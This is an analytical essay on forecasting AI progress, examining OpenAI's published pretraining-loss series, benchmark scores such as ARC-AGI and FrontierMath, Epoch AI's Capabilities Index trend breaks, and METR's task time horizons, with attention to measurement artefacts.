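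A forecaster also can't infer from a model's overall loss how likely it is to succeed at a particular task, because the loss averages over everything in the text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a new model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002, which would be too small to see on any chart of loss over the past decade.

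Compounding can't explain the MMLU result either, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. A model gets a question right when it gives the right letter more probability than any wrong one, so each question flips from wrong to right at a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues showed on other multiple-choice tasks that a score based on the probabilities rises smoothly. But the score on a whole exam rises abruptly only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

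A model with lower loss can even make more mistakes. Suppose a text has only two possible tokens at each point. One model always gives the right token a probability of 55%, so its first choice is never wrong, and its loss, measured as log-perplexity, is 0.60. Another gives the right token 99% in nine cases out of ten and 30% in the other. Its log-perplexity is only 0.13, but its first choice is wrong 10% of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves formally that perplexity can be an unsuitable measure for choosing between models of the kind now in use. In practice, models with lower loss usually perform better, so developers still track loss.

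### OpenAI's thirteen models

Outsiders had no long record of the loss for a leading company's models until November 2026, when OpenAI published one going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports this loss, as log-perplexity, for the company's base models on held-out code from its own codebase. Base models are networks that have been pretrained but not trained further. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, the probabilities in this table are e^(−loss), the typical probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

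| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning in text |
| Later models | below 0.8 | over 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |

These small differences also compound. Over a hundred tokens of code, a fall in prediction error of 0.08 per token makes the actual text about 3,000 times as probable.

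In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the series. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In the terms used for the other records, this is a trend break, not a jump. They excluded the newest point, a model that OpenAI uses internally, from the fit.

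The first of those lines averages over uneven progress. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.1 between the start of 2022 and the break. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone are 0.08 apart, and OpenAI released them at most 15 months apart, in 2022 and March 2023. That is a fall of at least 0.06 a year, or about 0.27 a year counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is faster than the pace of 2026. It would be more accurate to say that the loss fell quickly, stayed flat for almost three years, and then fell quickly again. On that reading, 2026 looks more like a return to an earlier fast pace than a departure from all earlier experience.

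### Why the flat years were not flat in ability

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very similar pretraining scores, though almost three years separate the two models. Few people who used both would call them equally capable. The scores are similar because most of OpenAI's progress during those years came from work done after pretraining, which the scores don't measure.

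A base model's loss measures its error in predicting existing text one token at a time, without reasoning first. Reasoning models can work through a problem before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A model that learns to check its work will solve more problems, but its base model will predict OpenAI's code no better than before. Pachocki acknowledges, in the list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that reasoning in text drastically raises capability without reducing perplexity.

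Other measures sped up while the loss was flat. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This speedup came almost two years before the loss began to fall faster. A forecaster who looked only at the loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* argued that GPT-5 probably did not have a much better base model than its predecessors, and that pretraining was bringing weaker returns than before. The published series supports that description of OpenAI up to 2025, but it would have been a poor guide to the following year, because the returns recovered within months.

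### Could the measurement have produced the break?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how it was measured. His remark has been published only second-hand, by thezvi, who doubts it but allows that it could be right and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The small size matters less for comparing models than for judging any one of them, because all the models are tested on the same text and an unusually hard file raises every model's prediction error. The greater risk is that a small set of one company's code represents only a narrow kind of text.

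Companies have worked hard to make their models good at programming. If OpenAI put more code, or code more like its own, into the training data in 2026, loss on this set would fall faster than loss on text in general. For this reason, Patel and Han chose not to compare their models by loss on one fixed set. They had varied the training data, so the comparison would have favoured models trained on data that resembled the test set. They used ten simple benchmarks instead. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. He chose the set because OpenAI relies on it most.

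With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2, on the same held-out code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's. This is some evidence that OpenAI's recent scores don't merely reflect familiarity with its own code, though Microsoft works closely enough with OpenAI that the check isn't fully independent. One result also isn't enough to show when Microsoft's loss began to fall.

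Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used the same tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to guess, so the average rises even if the model predicts the code as well as before. Suppose GPT-4 scores 0.91 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts that file into 950 tokens, the same total works out to 0.96 per token.

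A switch of that kind would have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With the numbers in the example, the fall before 2026 would have been nearer 0.04 a year than 0.02, and the speed-up about fourfold instead of sevenfold. But only another switch at about the same time could have created a sharp bend in February 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o came out. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the raw text and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

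As the loss approaches the floor, further falls get smaller and harder, so equal steps on the chart may represent very unequal amounts of progress. The floor cannot explain away the break, however, because allowing for it rescales the chart smoothly, and smooth rescaling preserves the ratio of the slopes on either side of a corner. Pachocki has described a model at about 0.76. The next table estimates how much more computing would have produced each fall if nothing else had improved, using the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues. They fitted that exponent to other text, so only the pattern across the estimates deserves attention.

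| Assumed floor | From 0.99 to 0.91 | From 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 times | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 3 times | 19 times |
| 0.60 | 4 times | 74 times |
| 0.65 | 6 times | 270 times |

The later fall represents a larger gain than the earlier one on every line of the chart, and a much larger one if the floor is close. Pachocki expects models to reach between 0.68 and 0.7, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower than that. Beyond this, the chart doesn't show whether the gain is sixfold or several hundredfold.

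The most serious weakness is the small number of data points. Two joined lines have four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date when the slope changes), and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had at most thirteen models from which to estimate them. The steep line covers less than a year. The models also differ in size. thezvi reads the graph as giving GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, about the same score as GPT-5.5, which came after the slope changed. If that reading is right, a chart of the lowest prediction error to date would show a sudden drop in 2025, and part of the fall in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

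Even with these caveats, the drop to below 0.8 is large compared with the changes since GPT-4. The ratio of seven is much less certain. It comes from fitting one straight line to a steep year and three flat ones, depends on a few recent models, and may not correct for a tokenizer change.

Data from other companies would be more informative than further analysis of these thirteen points. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). The paper shows loss falling over time at both companies. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next.

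### What sped it up, and for how long

According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says in a footnote that the steep fall in 2026 came mainly from long-term investment in research and computing and only partly from automation, though it also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a possible history in which OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then produced a model internally named Spud in about March 2026, close to the corner in METR's graph. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had more computing power than it had been able to use well, and gw estimates that the five or six months before GPT-6.2 left time for one or more larger training runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs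 take three to four months.

gw offers this as the explanation to beat and not as established fact, and complains that METR's analysis left it out. It deserves that status. It accounts for the flat years and the steep fall together, it agrees with OpenAI's footnote, and it needs no sudden change in how fast research gets done. Its weak point is that it relies on public remarks and on guesses about which model was which.

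If prediction error fell in 2026 because OpenAI was working through a backlog of old ideas and idle computing, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used these up. If AI systems are increasingly finding the improvements themselves, the fall should continue or steepen. Pachocki leans towards the second explanation for the near future. He thinks that simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, and that many basic advances in pretraining could start arriving in quick succession as soon as 2027. His main example comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after it moved to the model with a prediction error of about 0.76, the model began solving long-standing questions one after another.

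That burst could have happened without a jump in the loss. Every step of a proof has to hold, much like every token in the hundred-token answers in the earlier table, so a modest gain per step could turn almost no successes into many. thezvi also objects that everything about the models was improving at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute the gains in mathematics to lower perplexity in particular.

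A model line that started at 0.76 and kept improving at the rate METR found for 2026 would reach 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window, in a little over five months. At the earlier rate, it would take more than three years. Pachocki expects transformative abilities in that window but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also couldn't have known beforehand which abilities would come with an error of 0.91 or 0.8.

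## Benchmark scores: sudden rises on single tests, a steadier climb on a combined index

It is hard to tell from a model's prediction error which tasks it can do, so most people follow AI progress through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as an exam, a collection of programming problems or a game. Scores on single benchmarks often rise far more abruptly than prediction error falls, and forecasters have to decide how much of that abruptness comes from the models.

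### ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted tasks on which memorised knowledge would help very little. Version 2 keeps the format but has harder rules. Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of these games.

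The table gives scores for leading general-purpose models.

| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 76% |
| 1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| 2 | March 2025 | Best models at launch | under 5% |
| 2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
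| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

On version 1, general-purpose language models gained five points in four years and then about 70 points within months. Programs that contestants wrote specially for the test were already improving during the slow years. Their scores rose from about 20% in 2020 to 33% by the end of 2023, and passed 50% in 2024. OpenAI had also trained its o3 preview on the test's public practice tasks.

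Models went from scoring almost nothing on version 2 to nearly solving it in about a year and a half. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports scores of 95% for OpenAI's model and 90% for Anthropic's, so the result doesn't depend on one company.

The 62.7% on version 3 comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 99.9% using a different harness, which OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. About 37 points of the apparent rise from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% therefore come from the change of harness.

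The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI corrected the set between those dates and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

Models that improve at a perfectly steady pace can produce scores like these. A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so a score usually traces an S-curve as ability rises, even if ability itself has no ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

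score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is the test's slope, which is high when its tasks are about equally hard. Suppose *C* starts three units below *D* and rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score, slope 1 | Score, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 5% |
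| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

With a slope of 1, the yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7. Progress would seem to be speeding up to someone who saw only the first four scores and slowing down to someone who saw only the last four. With a slope of 3, the score barely changes for two years and then rises from 5% to 95% in the next two.

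Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling to finish the card-based strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of those runs but only 17% at the hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 85%. A journalist could therefore report that the same model had mastered the game or that it was still a weak player, depending on the difficulty setting.

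The logistic curve can't show, however, whether ability on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly or quickly between 2020 and 2024, because GPT-3 scored zero. To recover ability from a score, one takes the log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. GPT-3 may have been just short of solving its first task or very far from it.

### Which tests people keep

Benchmark makers also influence which part of the curve people see. A test can't rank models if they all pass or all fail it. Researchers therefore write new tests just beyond the reach of current models and drop a test once the top scores approach the maximum. According to Epoch AI, reaching that point usually takes one to three years. The ARC Prize Foundation released the second version of its test only three months after o3's result on the first.

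Because of this selection, scores on almost any popular test start low and end high within a few years. Viewed together, these scores look like a series of sudden jumps even if ability has risen in a straight line. The time it takes to reach high scores also depends on how wide a range of difficulty a test covers, so systems would get there sooner on a series of narrower tests even if AI progress had not accelerated.

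Changing the tests in an index can also change scores when the models stay the same. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes one week in September 2026 in which Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, revised its index twice. Before the revisions, GPT-6 Astra had 61 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 66. The company first removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the top models had mastered, and added new tests, which left Astra at 55 and Fable at 57. Three days later it added two more tests, and Fable's lead disappeared, with both models at 53.

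### Joining the tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to measure progress over a longer period than any one test can cover. It uses the method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume the logistic formula above, giving each model a single ability and each benchmark its own difficulty and slope. They then fit these values to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings.

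For example, suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy test and a newer one scores 73%. If the test has a slope of 1, the models are two units apart. On a hard test, also with a slope of 1, the newer model scores 12% and the newest scores 50%, which is another two units. The newest model is therefore four units above the oldest, although the two were never given the same test. In practice the computer also has to estimate the slopes, which requires many models whose tests overlap.

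The calculation uses neither release dates nor training costs, so a smooth rise in ability over time isn't built into it. Ability still rose fairly smoothly. Among models that set a record on release, Ho and colleagues found that it grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The scale's zero point and unit size are chosen, as they are for the ability scale that Nguyen and Fithian used. Epoch AI sets both for its public index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes 0.55 units about 13 points. Because the zero point is chosen, a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. The index also has no maximum.

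The choice of a logistic formula matters more. Epoch AI suggests that a gain from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the formula creates these equal intervals. Going from 27% to 50% on a test counts for as much as going from 50% to 73% only because the logistic curve makes the two equal. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis grants that this affects fine detail more than the overall picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. His more fundamental objection is that even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions would not measure general capability, just as someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4.

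A single number also can't show where each model is stronger or weaker. The fit is good on benchmarks with many results, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that relies on images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

The index lets us check whether the S-curve alone explains a leap on a single test. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155 on the index, Claude Opus 5 scores 162 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169, which makes two equal steps of 7 points. Under the formula, equal steps in ability should add equal amounts to the log-odds on any one test. On ARC-AGI-3, the first step added about 4.5 and the second only 1.4. Scores near zero are imprecise, but even if Opus 4.6's true score were 2% instead of 0.5%, the first step would still have added about 3. A steady rise in general ability therefore doesn't explain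 the early part of the leap. Something particular to this kind of test probably contributed, perhaps training on similar games.

### The trend break of April 2024

To test whether progress on the index had changed speed, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record on release. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a corner, trying 5,000 possible dates for the corner. The lines fit best with the corner at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. This is 1.85 times as fast, which is the speed-up of about 90% mentioned earlier.

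Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The two lines scored better on both, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. In 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, they scored better about 90% of the time on the first measure and 80% on the second. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Some speed-up is therefore likely, but its size and date are uncertain.

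Ho and colleagues ran a similar search and also found a change of pace in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. That fell just short of the twofold change they required to count an acceleration as detected. When they tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38). The two analyses also use much the same benchmark scores, so their agreement on the date adds little evidence.

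A back-test gives a better idea of how much error the break would have caused in a forecast. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, and compared it with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low, even though they had deliberately chosen the worst moment to make one and every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model.

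A forecast based on the slow rate from before April 2024 would have had a larger error. Adding 8.3 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 gives about 139 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. That forecast would have missed about half of the actual gain.

Since the break, the record score has again risen in a straight line. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for models without reasoning. On this scale, the last two years look like fast linear progress, with no sign up to mid-2026 that the pace was rising. A linear rise in the index doesn't imply linear practical effects, because five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

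### What changed in 2024

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the break, although the first ones came out in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date and just outside the 90% interval. The method may explain this gap. It fits two lines that must meet, so it can't represent a jump, and if reasoning models caused one, the best-fitting break will tend to come before it. The separate lines that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models do show a jump. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other was at 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far less than the decades or centuries of progress in the historical discontinuities that AI Impacts counted.

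Reinforcement learning is hard to separate from reasoning as a cause of the speedup. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they taught models to reason in text and gave them more computing power to answer each question. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the three measures that sped up concentrate on those two fields.

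The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The result fits the idea that the speed-up came from training on particular kinds of work. The evidence is weak, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

Unusually slow progress in 2023 may explain more of the break than either. The next table divides the record into four periods. The first uses Epoch AI's longer series, and the other three use its later series.

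| Period | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM, 109 | GPT-4, 126 | 13 |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 | 0.3 |
| February 2024 to February 2025, without reasoning models | Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 11 |
| September 2024 to June 2026, reasoning models | o1-mini, 136.6 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 15 |

The slow rate before April 2024 is an average of a fast stretch and a year in which the record hardly moved. Once that pause ended, models without reasoning were already gaining 11 points a year. Reasoning models have gained 15 points a year, but the increase from 11 to 15 is much smaller than the increase from 8 to 15 that the two-line fit suggests. OpenAI's loss followed a similar pattern. It changed quickly, stayed flat for almost three years, and then changed quickly again.

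The early scores are uncertain. GLaM, a Google model, has a 90% interval from 89 to 116, so the 13 points a year in the first row could be far off. The flat year depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126, which has an interval of 121 to 130. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122. If the original version's true score was closer to 122, the record rose by several points over the year and the break was smaller.

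Lewis suggests the break may come from the benchmarks rather than the models. Around 2024, researchers produced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. These tests also separate models more sharply, with slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of older tests. He thinks METR's time horizon may bend in 2024 for a similar reason, since it also combines easier tasks with harder ones of a different kind.

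Switching to a different kind of test partway up the scale can create a corner, and the earlier argument doesn't rule this out because it covers only smooth changes of scale. Steeper tests alone wouldn't create one, since Ho and colleagues' formula estimates a slope for each test. The new tests would also have to differ in some other way, such as measuring a different mixture of skills. That is plausible here, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. One check would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks taken by models from both before and after 2024.

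The scores support the slow year more clearly than the other explanations, so the break looks partly like a return to an earlier pace. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning probably account for the small jump in September 2024 and some of the speed since. Nobody yet knows how much the new tests exaggerated the break. The cause matters for forecasts because a new training method might raise the rate again, whereas a recovery from a slow year can recur only after another slow year.

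### Does Claude Fable 5.2 mark a second break?

Anthropic, which also keeps its own version of the index, released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The model scored 174, above the previous high of 169 shared by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the new score is above the trend for reasoning models but call it "just one data point".

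The trend that Epoch AI fitted to models up to June 2026 gives about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is six points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the top of the interval. About one record in twenty should be that high, and there have been about fifteen records since September 2024, so one such result is not remarkable.

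| Record-setting model | Score | Trend at release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

The stronger evidence for a break is that the last two records were both above the trend, the second by more. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose at about 28 points a year, double the earlier rate. But that rate is measured from a model almost exactly on the trend line to the most extreme result in the series, and choosing dates this way makes any noisy trend look steeper.

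A change in scoring also complicates the comparison. The trend comes from the old method, while the newest score comes from a Bayesian version that gives a better-justified range for each model's ability. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it is unlikely to explain a six-point gap.

The timing doesn't match the other sign of acceleration very well either. METR placed the corner in OpenAI's loss in February 2026, but the index stayed close to its old trend until at least June. The two could still be connected, because the loss measures base models at one company, and a better base model can take months of further training to become a product.

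We should learn more from the next few sets of results than from further analysis of the current one. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a true doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months if all the models sped up and the data were only moderately noisy. Their method also gives false alarms, so even a detection would need support from other evidence.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports the company's claim that its model beat Anthropic's by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. A win on one test can't be converted into an index score. The index also doesn't measure price, so if companies shift effort toward making models cheaper, it won't show that progress.

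By May 2027, the three possibilities will be easier to tell apart. If Fable 5.2 scored high by chance and the old trend holds, the best models should score around 175, barely above Fable 5.2's current score. If the index jumped once and then returned to rising 14 points a year, they should score about 181. If the rate has doubled, they should score closer to 188.

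## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, which anyone can picture, whereas a score on Epoch AI's index has no meaning outside the index. Forecasts such as the scenario *AI 2027* build on the time horizon, but people easily misread it if they don't know the details of the method.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing how long people take to complete tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a few seconds. One longer task, described in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes a programmer about eight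 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The geometric mean of four and nine hours, for example, is six hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times testers took when checking the task.

Each AI model then attempts every task six times, using software that gives it tools and manages its steps. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

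p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the task length at which *p* is 0.8, is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, which gives predicted success rates of 93% on ten-minute tasks, 81% on one-hour tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 37% on thirty-hour tasks. Because success falls off slowly with task length, the model would still fail some tasks much shorter than 12 hours and complete some that are longer.

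These percentages are also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

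### A flat year, then a faster climb

The table lists some of METR's results. The first three rows come from its original tasks, and the others come from a larger suite it introduced in January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | February 2019 |
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | May 2020 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | March 2022 |
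| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | March 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | March 2024 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | – | December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | – | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | spring 2026 |

The estimates in the last rows are much less certain than they look. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. For its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

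Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the 50% horizon doubled about every 216 days. The horizon and the record on Epoch AI's index then both stayed flat for the same year. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 94 days. Progress on the index was only slightly faster after the flat year than before it, while the horizon grew more than twice as fast, so recovery from a slow year can't fully explain the horizon's faster growth.

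Some of the increase in the time horizon was easier to achieve than it looks on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models' horizons could rise quickly through that range. But o1's horizon was already above that range at the end of 2024, and from o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon still doubled every 102 days, or every 147 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval.

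METR's own fits use all the leading models in a period instead of two endpoints.

| Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| since 2023 | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 89 days |

The slope of the trend line depends heavily on its starting date. A line that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that starts in 2023, because it leaves out the flat year and begins at the end of it, when the horizon was low for its date.

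The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) reports that, for the same models, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. The task length estimated for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4, while GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and so track a slightly different trend.

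The fits of 131 and 89 days also predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The fix cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12, equivalent to about five weeks of progress, but barely changed the trend. Metavert gives a corrected doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158.

Epoch AI's index suggests a similar pace. If five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as they did when Epoch AI launched the index, then 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and the 8.3 points a year before April 2024 means one every 220 days. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five-point rule came from comparing the index with the horizon on the same models.

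Compounding could explain part of the exponential shape. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others showing that small gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. If every step of a task fails with the same small probability ε, the model has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/ε steps, so each halving of the failure rate doubles the horizon. The hotel-booking example uses the same arithmetic but tracks success instead of length. A failure rate that fell by a steady percentage each year would produce METR's straight line.

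Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is ten times as long as its 80% horizon, but the simple version of this account predicts a ratio of about three, because it assumes that models fail at random at an even rate. Models are instead reliably good at some kinds of task and reliably bad at others, as GPT-5's results showed. A longer horizon partly means that models have become reliably good at whole kinds of task they used to be bad at.

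The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after the January update, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up quickly because it used little of their computing power at first. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once it took up a large share of that power. Even then, after two years of doubling every three and a half months, models' horizons would have been about ten times as long as under the old trend.

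### From half a day to a working month

In March 2025, METR predicted in its first paper on time horizons that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings away. Counting from February 2026, those doublings would take 338 days at METR's shortest doubling time and 786 days at its longest.

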